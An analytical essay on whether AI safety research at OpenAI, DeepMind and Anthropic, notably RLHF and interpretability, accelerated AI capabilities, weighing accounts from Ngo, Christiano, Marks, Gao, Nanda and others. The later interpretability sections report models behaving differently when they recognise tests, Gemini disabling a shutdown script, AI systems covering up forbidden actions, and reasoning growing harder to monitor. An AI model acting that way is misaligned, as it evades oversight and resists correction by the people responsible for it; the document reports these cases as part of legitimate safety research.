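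DeepMind came to language models later. When Ngo joined in 2018, its most senior researchers were more interested in agents that learned in virtual worlds. Its co-founder Shane Legg had recently set up one team to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and another to work on its safety, and both teams had trouble recruiting. Ngo credits Irving's arrival with starting a serious push into language models, and quotes Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* in support. Irving told his colleagues that they were falling behind. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and Irving then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had expected RLHF to fail, but later said that a real chatbot needed it.

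Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Its first paper described training a general assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers argued that because capable general models now existed, people working on alignment needed a good excuse not to work on the problem directly. They then trained an assistant with RLHF, and later replaced much of the human feedback with AI feedback.

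| Project | Lab and year of publication | Safety reason that researchers gave |
|---|---|---|
| First RLHF agents | OpenAI, 2017 | Show that AI can learn from costly human judgements |
| WebGPT | OpenAI, 2021 | Models that can look things up might be more honest |
| Gopher | DeepMind, 2021 | Good safety research might need larger models |
| General language assistant | Anthropic, 2021 | Give alignment researchers a capable model to work on |
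| InstructGPT | OpenAI, 2022 | Make models do what people intend |
| Sparrow | DeepMind, 2022 | Use human judgements to align chatbots |

These reasons are all plausible, but Ngo thinks a far-sighted capabilities researcher would have done almost the same work that OpenAI's RLHF papers describe. He adds that the more ambitious oversight methods that were supposed to justify RLHF mostly never followed. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to work on them in a more principled way, and neither got very far.

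### What InstructGPT's raters preferred

OpenAI reported in 2022 that its raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For typical customer requests, training on human feedback did more to please people than a hundredfold increase in size. This was commercially valuable because small models are much cheaper to run.

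The result does not mean that the small model knew more or reasoned better. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might answer a question with a list of similar questions. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because InstructGPT had first gone through supervised fine-tuning. Ngo, citing a chart in OpenAI's paper, writes that the larger model had too. If so, RLHF accounts for most of the difference. But the paper's summary describes the larger model only as GPT-3. If that model was untuned, the result shows only the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

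Beth Barnes pointed out to Ngo that InstructGPT may also have learned the tastes of the particular people who rated it. Ngo at first thought this made little difference, but later conceded that it could shrink InstructGPT's advantage considerably. OpenAI found that raters who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, which partly answers Barnes's objection.

Two later OpenAI models allow a closer comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference in quality was real but modest. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use, talked directly to the public, and showed people how far language models had come since GPT-3. But text-davinci-002 also learned from human ratings, so this comparison cannot show how a chatbot trained without human feedback would have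 done.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed with Christiano. He cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which apparently launched without RLHF and soon behaved so erratically that Habryka called it "economically unviable". Another commenter replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since Sydney often repeated itself and other models without RLHF did not. RLHF made chatbots better products, but nobody has shown that they would have failed without it.

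### Ngo's argument

Many alignment researchers hoped to advance alignment faster than capabilities. Ngo argues that this goal was too vague to rule much out, because anyone can imagine a future in which their project helps. He sees this in arguments about an *overhang*, a stock of unused chips, money or ideas that could make AI improve suddenly. Some researchers argued for using up the overhang early, so that progress would be slower later, when AI would be more dangerous. According to Ngo, people applied this argument to whatever they wanted to speed up, and assumed that something else would limit progress. That assumption fails if safety researchers find reasons to speed up everything.

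Ngo later described how the label "alignment research" could spread to work that helps only indirectly. Some research addresses the hardest parts of alignment directly. Other research is meant to make that work possible, as Christiano intended with RLHF. Building larger models can then count as alignment research because RLHF needs them. If each step has a 50% chance of helping the next, RLHF has a 50% chance of helping with the hardest parts and building larger models has a 25% chance, yet people may respect both equally.

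Colleagues could have challenged weak links, but Ngo thinks they were too afraid of criticising powerful people. He believes Christiano's reputation lent support to OpenAI's whole strategy, although Christiano told him he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Ngo found no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from while Christiano worked there. Ngo admits that he and most other alignment researchers at the company did no better.

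Ngo says that many people in the field want to "pull some lever that feels important", and that such levers tend to bring money, prestige and access to power. His explanation combines researcher enthusiasm, peer norms and career incentives. Even if he is right that people rationalise, we would not know which of these mattered most.

### What Ngo saw and what he inferred

Ngo is most convincing when he writes about himself. He says that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI in 2021. He once voted down a post that criticised alignment researchers' reluctance to challenge AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. He heard its chief executive, Sam Altman, argue in person that faster progress towards AGI would reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo remembers "flinching away" from the possibility that he should stop taking Altman at his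 word. He changed his mind only when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have increased the supply of computing power.

These admissions make Ngo look bad, so he had little reason to invent them. They show that prestige influenced where he worked, and that deference influenced what he believed and was willing to criticise. But he doesn't describe giving up a safety project because colleagues admired something else.

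WebGPT comes closer. Ngo remembers Schulman arguing that web access would make models more honest. He names three alignment-motivated researchers who joined the project and infers that this argument was enough to persuade them. Another person, then on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team, recalls telling everyone involved that the argument was bad. So not every colleague was too afraid to object, and the WebGPT researchers went ahead after hearing the objection. They may have sincerely disagreed with it, or wanted to do the project anyway.

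Ngo's inferences about other people's motives are less reliable, and he had to withdraw one of them. In 2020 Amodei's team published a paper on *scaling laws*, showing that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters. Ngo originally cited it as research that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even though it would speed up AI. Readers responded with evidence that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo explained that he had no inside information and had assumed Amodei's support because Amodei led the work and was the paper's senior author.

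The retraction doesn't affect his first-hand memories. But he had inferred Amodei's motives from the fact that a project went ahead, and he relies on similar reasoning elsewhere. He admits, for example, that he does not remember how the ChatGPT team justified the launch, or whether it used safety arguments.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano argues that researchers needed to try the simple method before they could make much progress on its flaws. Few people would have cared about a prediction that RLHF would eventually fail if nobody had built a system with it. Working systems let researchers test such predictions, produce realistic examples of models misleading their supervisors, and learn how to put alignment ideas into practice. He also thinks it was unrealistic to hope that nobody else would think of RLHF. If RLHF carries special risks, studying it makes people more likely to avoid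 them.

Christiano's "wild guess" was that his work from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI a few days closer. He thought that cancelling the release of ChatGPT might have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated the acceleration at 8 to 16 weeks. He thought ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, much of it aimed at AGI, and had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Both men were guessing, and there is no way to check what would have happened without ChatGPT.

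If somebody else would soon have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano argues in his defence, the early work did little harm but also less good. When a commenter objected that this would make the work neutral at best, Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that this is how most science has its effect. But an earlier start helps both safety researchers and companies with products to sell, so the net effect depends on which group used the extra time better.

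Christiano concedes that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. So researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on ideas that suited small models. He calls this the most compelling argument against the value of the RLHF work. He also thinks the larger harm, if there was one, came from safety-minded people helping to train language models rather than from RLHF.

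Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the big labs with no career at OpenAI to protect, provides some support for Christiano. He praised a follow-up paper in which Christiano's team trained models to summarise text. He liked that the team had expected the method to break down if a model pursued the reward too hard, and had measured when it did. When Ngo learned of Yudkowsky's praise, he moved somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looked bad in hindsight.

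### Why the two kinds of work overlap

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, also defended the field in a long exchange with Ngo. Marks agreed that alignment research had made AI more commercially valuable, but thought this was basically inevitable. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems, so a company that fixes them will have a better product. Someone who studies alignment will also run into questions about capabilities. Marks argued that refusing to ask those questions makes for bad science, and that keeping the answers secret slows everyone down.

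Simple methods should come first because they provide a baseline. Suppose researchers try debate before RLHF and find that it makes a model more accurate. All of the improvement might have come from the human judgements used in training, and the researchers cannot tell unless they have already tested ordinary human feedback. Marks also values practical uses as a check on whether an insight is real, because researchers can convince themselves that an elegant idea works.

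Marks thinks safety work has achieved more than Ngo acknowledges. Today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out rough accounts of their reasoning, which people can monitor. They can also help with tasks whose answers are hard to check, such as investigating how another AI behaved. Marks suspects that much of this comes from building AI out of language models, which safety researchers had defended as less dangerous than the alternatives.

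It is hard to know how much credit the safety researchers deserve. As Christiano pointed out, Google researchers doing ordinary language work invented the transformer, the design behind these models. Alec Radford then developed OpenAI's method of training them on large amounts of text, and that work had nothing to do with alignment. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of this to luck, and Marks accepted that luck played some part.

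The two also disagree about what makes research good. Ngo wants people to investigate surprising behaviour out of curiosity, and thinks that asking only whether a method works teaches them very little. Marks thinks Ngo is too confident that he can recognise deep insights before anyone has tested them. Researchers can therefore prefer practical work because of a sincere view of science, even if that preference also suits their employer.

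Still, Marks took the criticism seriously. He wrote that he would have made the same choices in Christiano's position, so good evidence that those choices had made things worse would be a reason for him to change course too. He also found the overhang arguments bad or half-baked in retrospect. He compared the present situation to that of an engineer who works on weapons targeting to spare civilians, knowing that the work also makes the army more effective.

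Marks tests his motives by asking whether he would be happy for every AI developer to learn about his work. If so, he probably isn't doing it just to help Anthropic win. But he publishes less than he used to, and admits that this may be a bad sign. Some of his unpublished work is too dull to write up because it applies an obvious technique to problems specific to Anthropic's systems. Publishing some of the rest would reveal company secrets. Publishing other work would make rivals' models more valuable, so he would have to make the case for publication to colleagues who want to win the commercial race or fear speeding up competitors.

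This last reason is a rare first-hand account of colleagues making one choice harder than another. It concerns what Marks publishes rather than what he studies, and the colleagues' objections are partly commercial. But it is direct evidence that safety research closely related to capabilities work can go unpublished.

### No credit for holding back

Researchers who avoid advancing capabilities get "~zero credit for steps not taken," as Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, wrote in a reply to Ngo. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed making language models more capable by giving them space to write down intermediate steps and software that helps them act as agents. The group decided not to write up these ideas and went back to theory. Kulveit thinks publishing them might have made the members richer and better known. Instead, the group had trouble keeping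 staff and raising money, though its funding improved in 2026.

Restraint may also fail to keep an idea secret. If ten groups have the same idea and each has a 90% chance of keeping it quiet, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The group that publishes gets the credit, and nobody hears about the other nine. One commenter urged the research collective EleutherAI not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The technique later became standard, and the commenter is no longer sure that keeping quiet made any difference.

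This can influence a field even if nobody admires capabilities work for its own sake. People who publish useful ideas attract money, jobs and students, and gradually become the people newcomers meet. Kulveit adds that people admire Daniel Kokotajlo for the way he left OpenAI, but would hardly have noticed him if he had refused to join. Outsiders can't tell whether someone turned down a lab or couldn't get a job there.

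Some communities reward restraint. Habryka said that in his circle, having worked at a lab counts seriously against someone, especially if the work was on capabilities. Ngo credited Anthropic for not releasing its assistant, Claude, before ChatGPT. But the decision may have let ChatGPT become the household name, and one commenter wished Anthropic had released first.

Another commenter suggested that researchers could prove when they had a dangerous idea by publishing a coded fingerprint of it, then revealing the idea after somebody else had published it. Others objected that having an idea is a small part of making it work, and that writing up a convincing version would take a lot of effort. Kulveit doubts that most people can keep giving up status and money. He expects motivated reasoning to shift their beliefs until the rewarded work seems harmless, or even helpful.

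### When the question changes

People who join a lab to do safety research might begin by asking which project would help most, but may later ask whether a proposed project could ever help safety. Almost any capabilities project passes that test, because better models can help with research, and experience with them can reveal new risks. Anyone who objects must then show that the work will never be useful.

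This can happen in small steps. Suppose a researcher starts on a project worth 10 units to safety, and each new request from the company moves them to a project worth 20% less. No single request seems worth a fight or a resignation, but after five of them the researcher is doing work worth about 3 units. Managers can cause this by making the requests. Leo Gao's account of OpenAI suggests that colleagues can cause it too, by treating objections as unreasonable.

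The argument that WebGPT would make models more honest explains how the project could help, but it does not show that the project was the best use of several alignment researchers' time. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has made a similarly broad argument, according to a passage quoted in Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*. The organisation said that the boundary between safety and capabilities is fuzzy, and that people have a poor record of predicting what will help safety, so some capabilities work might reduce risk. That uncertainty is real, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that a given capabilities project will help.

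Ngo suggests that researchers state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and say so when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. For example, the WebGPT team could have stated in advance how much more honest they expected web access to make a model, and what result would persuade them to stop. Their colleagues could then have held them to those statements.

### Can worried staff change their colleagues?

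Safety researchers can also influence their colleagues. A commenter on Ellen's post argued that people's beliefs within an organisation tend to converge over time. If some employees keep making a persuasive case that AI could kill everyone, the whole company may become more careful. If they leave, less worried people will probably replace them. The commenter thought that a worried capabilities engineer might be even more persuasive than a safety researcher, because worrying is part of a safety researcher's job.

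80,000 Hours told Ellen that working at a lab could be the best career step for some people, even in a role outside safety. Ellen was not convinced. Managers can order people to do work they never agreed to do, and long hours among well-paid colleagues make it harder to keep an independent view. In Brock and Durlauf's model, too, a small worried minority may adopt the majority's choices.

In a comment to Ngo, a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff described a successful effort to influence the company. From 2018, DeepMind advised researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as alarmism inspired by science fiction. Mid-level staff had set this policy, and changing it took months of internal campaigning. The arrival of Irving and other respected safety researchers helped, and supporting safety gradually became a way to gain status.

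But Irving also persuaded DeepMind to take large language models seriously. A respected safety researcher can therefore win colleagues over both to safety and to a faster route to capable AI. Marks doubts that one more worried employee would change much at Anthropic, because many capabilities researchers there already care about safety. He finds the leadership responsive to good arguments and thinks better evidence about risks would help more than extra pressure from staff.

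### Other explanations

Commercial pressure explains little of the earliest work. Christiano and his colleagues developed RLHF before it mattered much to business, and many researchers doubted that it was practical. Commercial pressure explains more of the work after 2020, when OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 and could use InstructGPT to improve the product.

Management direction mattered too. Amodei influenced the design of the first RLHF project and led the scaling of GPT-3. But he also justified scaling as a way to help alignment research, so his staff could have been obeying a manager, trusting a respected colleague or acting on a safety argument. At DeepMind, Irving had to win over leaders who doubted that language was enough, so management orders don't explain how Gopher began. They may explain later work. Ellen had heard second-hand that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety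 researchers spend some of their time on Gemini, but could not confirm it.

Ngo notes that alignment researchers at all three companies enlarged language models and then trained them with RLHF. Some had defended language models as safer than systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning, so he takes their use of RLHF as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. But Irving took his research interests from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, so the three labs are closer to one group acting on shared beliefs than to three independent cases. Irving kept to his agenda after moving to a lab where most senior people preferred something else, which suggests that he was not just following his colleagues.

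Christiano's record also points to sincere belief. He described his approach two years before he joined OpenAI full-time, when it was unfashionable, and he left in 2021 to return to theory. Jacob Hilton, one of the WebGPT researchers, also went on to a small alignment theory organisation. A commenter thought these moves would be surprising if the two men had mainly wanted power and prestige. Ngo replied that a lab job brings diminishing returns after a few years, so his theory allows for people leaving. But if the theory is consistent with both staying and leaving, departures aren't evidence for or against it.

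Enthusiasm probably also played a part. One commenter remembered Amodei staying up late to write code when he was discovering machine learning, and saying he might be really good at it. Another thought most people in AI safety are, at heart, more excited by AI than repelled by it. A researcher like that could enjoy building a chatbot without colleagues' approval.

The case for peer influence is stronger for people who joined these projects later, after well-known alignment researchers had made the work respectable. The alignment researchers who joined WebGPT are the obvious people to study. If their earlier notes show that they already wanted to build something similar, Schulman's argument and their colleagues' approval probably changed little. If they dropped plans for work with no use in a product, without being refused compute or told to move, that would be much better evidence of peer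 influence than anything in Ngo's account.

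## Case history: interpretability research

Interpretability is a better case than training on human feedback for separating researchers' enthusiasm from commercial interest. Training on human feedback made chatbots more useful, so researchers who enjoyed that work were also doing what a company with a product would want. Researchers took up interpretability largely out of curiosity, and they still dispute whether it has made AI more capable.

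### What drew researchers in

Developers train a language model rather than design it, so they don't know in detail how it reaches an answer. But they can read its *activations*, the numbers that its artificial neurons produce as it processes text. Interpretability researchers first looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts, such as one that fired only when the text was about cats. They soon learned that no such neurons existed, according to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In 2023 they had more success with *features*, combinations of neurons that stand for a concept. For example, one feature in a tiny model with 512 neurons seemed to represent God.

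The main tool for finding features was the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on. It then tries to rebuild the original list from those strengths. If x̂ is the rebuilt list, training tries to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared term measures the error in rebuilding the activations. The other term penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. If only a few features are active at a time, a person has some chance of working out what each one means.

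Many researchers found interpretability exciting. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah, a founder of the field who works at Anthropic, describes the "exciting directions" that would open up if researchers could solve the field's basic problems. Tens of millions of dollars in funding followed, and interpretability became the largest topic in safety research by Silva's count of conference papers.

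Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who described his colleagues' preference for safety work that helps capabilities, has a simpler explanation for interpretability's popularity. It offers well-defined projects where people can make progress and quickly learn whether an idea works. Most research that might help align very powerful AI offers none of this, and Gao calls it "utterly soul grinding". Others add that interpretability is easier to explain to academics than the stranger parts of alignment, and that it teaches skills that lead to well-paid engineering jobs.

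Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind expects the field to do too much curiosity-driven science, because many researchers find that kind of work the most appealing (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

But enthusiasm was never the only reason for the work. Evan Hubinger described Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), two years before Anthropic existed, so Olah's interest in safety did not come from colleagues there. Managers also supported the work. In an essay on interpretability, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it a "tantalizing possibility" that people could understand AI systems before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful.

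### Looking where the light is

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, thinks most alignment researchers have drifted to problems where they can show progress. His essay *The Field of AI Alignment* begins with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight, because that is where he can see.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice works on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors that would show whether it is truthful. After a few months she realises that she is making no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, Geoffrey Irving's method for supervising AI. He soon has small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

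This is a selection effect, and it can be large even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 60% of the first group give up but only 10% of the second. After two years, 8 people remain on the hard problems and about 40 on the easy ones. A student who joined then would find five in six experienced colleagues working on easy problems, and might take this as their judgement about what was worth doing.

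Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything. He also imagines Carol, who glimpses the hardest part of a problem, sees no way to begin and "reflexively flinches away" to something easier. She may tell herself that the easier version will help a little, or that future AI systems will do the rest. Most often she doesn't think about it, because the people around her act as though her work is useful. Carol switches to the easier problem because the other one is so difficult, and a peer norm then keeps her there.

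His explanation of the labs depends on managers. In his example, an imaginary chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to build AGI and consults two safety thinkers. One believes that racing is incompatible with safety, while the other's views, read generously, could permit it. Sam makes the second thinker's view the company's official one. Researchers who later join because they share that view are sincere, but the company chose it because it was convenient.

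Wentworth asks readers to assume that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, and focuses on how this happened and what to do about it. He suggests recruiting people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist, who he thinks can make progress on the hard problems, and keeping them mostly separate from the current field. The story about Carol is nearly impossible to test, because he treats any reason she gives as a rationalisation and expects her to find another if someone refutes it. The selection story is easier to check, because someone could record what newcomers start on, who leaves and what they had produced by then. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems might be the right ones.

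His argument also gives no reason to expect a drift towards capabilities. Bob needs results to show his funders, and a diagram of a small model's inner workings would serve that purpose as well as a better chatbot would.

### Rockets and toy models

A critic on the forum LessWrong makes a different argument, comparing interpretability with the American space programme. Many people who built rockets for NASA wanted to explore space, but the government had a military reason to pay for the work, because the technology that takes a rocket to the Moon can also carry a warhead to another continent. Interpretability researchers may likewise want to understand AI or make it safe, while their employers pay because someone who understands a model can improve it.

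In this account, the researchers' enthusiasm is genuine, and nobody has to deceive them. Enthusiasm determines which researchers do the work, but how much gets done depends on the sponsor's interests. Interviews with the researchers would therefore reveal only idealism, and evidence of the sponsor's influence would have to come from budgets.

Critics of the analogy dispute its history. Less than half the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, and NASA spent a similar amount on spacecraft, which were of little use for missiles. NASA also tended to adapt existing military rockets, so much of the technology passed from the military to NASA. One critic thought the government mainly wanted to impress neutral countries during the Cold War. The analogy's author conceded that most of NASA's work had no direct military use, but still guessed that its budget would have been far smaller without the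 military overlap.

A lab could similarly fund interpretability to look responsible or to attract talented people, without expecting it to improve a model. It might also hope that some of these hires will later move to capabilities teams. One participant in the debate was confident that many young alignment researchers choose interpretability partly because it trains them as machine-learning engineers. Another doubted that Google DeepMind hires interpretability researchers with a later move to capabilities in mind, but found the idea plausible for junior staff at Anthropic. If researchers do move this way, interpretability could help capabilities even if its discoveries never did. Checking this would require tracking what these recruits worked on over several years.

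Another critic blames academic habits for keeping safety teams on toy problems. Researchers who worry about long-term harm from AI can't test for it directly, so they experiment on small models and describe the results in terms of long-term harm. The critic compares them to psychologists who want to understand the mind but test 20 undergraduates because that is all they can afford. Academics understand this convention and allow for it. At AI companies, however, researchers make many of the important decisions, so nobody objects when a team for "long-term safety research" mostly studies toy and short-term problems. The critic would rather hire people from information security, who are used to dealing with real threats.

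Interpretability research partly supports this criticism. By 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on simple models were failing on real ones. For example, the supposed God feature might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no connection to religion at all. Nanda and colleagues no longer recommend exploring freely in tiny models, because it is too easy to end up studying quirks that larger models don't share. But a small model can be a sensible first step, and some researchers still want to understand a one-layer model completely before they attempt two layers. Either way, the habit of studying toy models would lead a team away from capabilities research, since few discoveries about a toy model would improve a frontier model.

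### Has interpretability made AI more capable?

Gao answered the rocket analogy by saying that interpretability had not yet led to any major capability advance that would not have happened anyway. In his view, researchers find capability improvements without needing to trace what individual neurons are doing. The inventors of the transformer, for example, reasoned about how to make the most of chips that do many calculations at once, and DeepMind's Chinchilla project corrected a mistake in earlier advice about how much data to use in training.

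Gao compares interpretability to befriending random citizens to improve a country's economy. The citizens might explain how they respond to prices, but a finance minister would learn much more by studying interest rates and tariffs. He also thinks it is hard to advance capabilities by accident when a hundred clever, well-funded people are trying to do it on purpose. Working on capabilities directly is probably far more efficient.

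Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, gives several counterexamples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for seeing what an image-recognition network responds to, which helped them find a record-breaking network. Later, researchers discovered *induction heads*, parts of a transformer that detect a repeated sequence and predict that it will continue as before. The discovery led to better versions of a rival design, the state-space model.

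Potts and Gao could both be right, because Potts shows that interpretability has improved some models, while Gao denies that it has made a major difference to AI progress overall. Gao had also heard about a design of this kind, Hyena, and expected most such alternatives to the standard transformer to disappoint.

A less visible benefit is harder to rule out. One person replied to Gao that Olah's work had shaped how a great many people think about neural networks, much as a good textbook on linear algebra helps engineers who never cite it. Gao answered that the most important intuitions seemed to come from elsewhere, but that he couldn't go into much detail. He works at a lab that keeps its methods secret, so he knows more than outsiders do but can't give them the evidence. He also does interpretability research, which gives him a motive to think it harmless.

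Even if the intuitions helped, they would not explain why a lab paid for the work, because every competitor could read the same papers. Gao thinks lab leaders find interpretability much more attractive than "weird philosophy" but much less attractive than RLHF.

Gao doesn't know whether interpretability will ever beat direct work on capabilities, but he expects it to start helping as it improves. The startup Goodfire is trying to make that happen. Its *Intentional Design* argues that interpretability could let developers steer training while it runs and rethink how they build AI. If the company succeeds, much of interpretability will become capability-adjacent, including research that people did out of pure curiosity.

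### Google DeepMind changes course

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that they had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They now start with a goal that would help AGI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Next they look for a *proxy task*, a measurable problem in today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only if those fail.

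They gave two main reasons for the change. Models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as apparent scheming, which researchers could previously only speculate about. The ambitious approach had also disappointed them, especially their own research on sparse autoencoders.

The team spent much of 2024 on that research. It found ways to rebuild activations more accurately with the same number of active features, but didn't know what the improvement meant. If a new design cut the error from 20% to 15%, nobody could say whether 15%, or even 5%, was low enough to catch a model lying. "This is a number and we can try to do better on this," Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement. He doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024.

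When the team tried to use the method, it found that one of its predictions was mostly false: detectors built from a few understandable features generally didn't work better on unfamiliar text. Sparse autoencoders were good at revealing things that nobody had thought to look for, but cruder methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

Nanda's favourite example comes from Anthropic. Its tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team calculated a *steering vector*, the difference between the model's activations when a prompt described a test and when a prompt described a real user. If a model had three neurons, with activations of (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) for the test and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) for the user, the vector would be (0.8, 0, 0.2). When the team subtracted such a vector from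 the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, though the field had spent years developing them. The vector could also have introduced some misalignment itself, though Nanda and colleagues doubt it.

In another case, the team could explain a model's behavior by reading its written reasoning, without looking inside the model. Google's Gemini sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The reasoning showed that Gemini was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that the shutdown came first, Gemini always complied.

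Nanda and colleagues say they hadn't worked this way before because interpretability researchers, themselves included, have a "strong bias" towards techniques that are exciting, fancy and intellectually satisfying. They say this bias often leads to poor decisions. They also warn against getting "nerd-sniped", the word Calvin French-Owen used for how most research starts at OpenAI. To avoid this, they explore an idea for about two weeks before checking whether it has led anywhere.

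This is some of the best first-hand evidence that enthusiasm affects what a safety team at a frontier lab does. The researchers describe their own mistakes, and they had results to compare with their expectations. They were attracted by the work's elegance, and by their account this took time away from more useful safety research. They don't mention any benefit to Google's models.

#### Objections to the change

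Richard Ngo doubted that researchers should choose projects by their likely impact. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. They want some people to continue it, but think the next person to join the field should probably be more pragmatic.

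Four days after their announcement, Gao published a fuller defence of the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares understanding a model to using a debugger, which can expose several false assumptions at once, whereas simpler tests give a programmer only one clue at a time. He also thinks a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if researchers know why it works. His team had recently trained small models whose behaviour it could explain with about half a dozen neurons and other components. A 2022 explanation of similarly complex behaviour had needed more than two dozen much larger parts, but the comparison is less direct because his team built its models to be easy to interpret.

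Gao concedes that peer norms are holding this research back. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of whether an explanation is complete, so researchers use weaker tests. Someone who adopted a stricter test might do better science but get a result that looked no more impressive than older ones, so researchers don't want to write that paper. He proposes that the field give more credit for rigour. Researchers elsewhere in AI also prefer measures on which they can show progress, such as prestigious benchmarks, but a higher score on an interpretability test doesn't make the model any more capable.

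A sceptic replied that no person could fully understand a system as detailed as a large model, and that settling for partial understanding would make Gao's approach much the same as the pragmatic one. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, published in 2026, instead criticises the pragmatic approach. It argues that interpretability takes more resources than methods that ignore a model's insides, so if everyone judges both by results on tasks, only the research that performs best will survive, whether or not it explains anything. Pragmatism could then produce its own version of the streetlight effect Wentworth described.

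### Anthropic follows a year later

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. It had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted over the previous year towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

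Lindsey's reasons concern present danger more than DeepMind's did. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but newer models can do more without writing anything down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AI systems had also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why.

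The team had also found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, while tools for translating activations into text were improving. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* says that trained researchers still had to carefully interpret the output of earlier tools, including sparse autoencoders. The newer method produces ordinary sentences, which can, for example, list the rhymes a model is considering before it writes the next line of a poem. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* points out that the translator can make things up.

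Lindsey's team let curiosity guide more of its work than Nanda's did. Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey's team likes to take an interesting question and "mess around" until it finds an answer, using measurable tasks mainly as a final check. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if the team made the model act as though it were talking to real users. Nanda and colleagues attribute the team's success partly to good research taste and partly to early access to new models, where there is plenty to discover. Enthusiasm can therefore lead to useful safety research if the researchers choose a good starting point.

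### Evidence, fashion or the labs' needs

The DeepMind team moved away from the method after several of its predictions failed, and this disappointing evidence explains the change well. But critics had asked for this kind of evidence long before. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* called for any approach to show either improving results on a useful task or a clear argument for why it would eventually help. Nanda and others on the team thank their colleague Rohin Shah for being right about many of their points well before they were. The team's taste for elegant methods may help explain why it took so long to look for such evidence.

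Evidence alone could not settle whether full understanding was worth pursuing. Gao knew about the same failures and still thought it was, partly because his own results were improving. He and Nanda may disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous, since Nanda's team particularly values work that pays off within two to five years.

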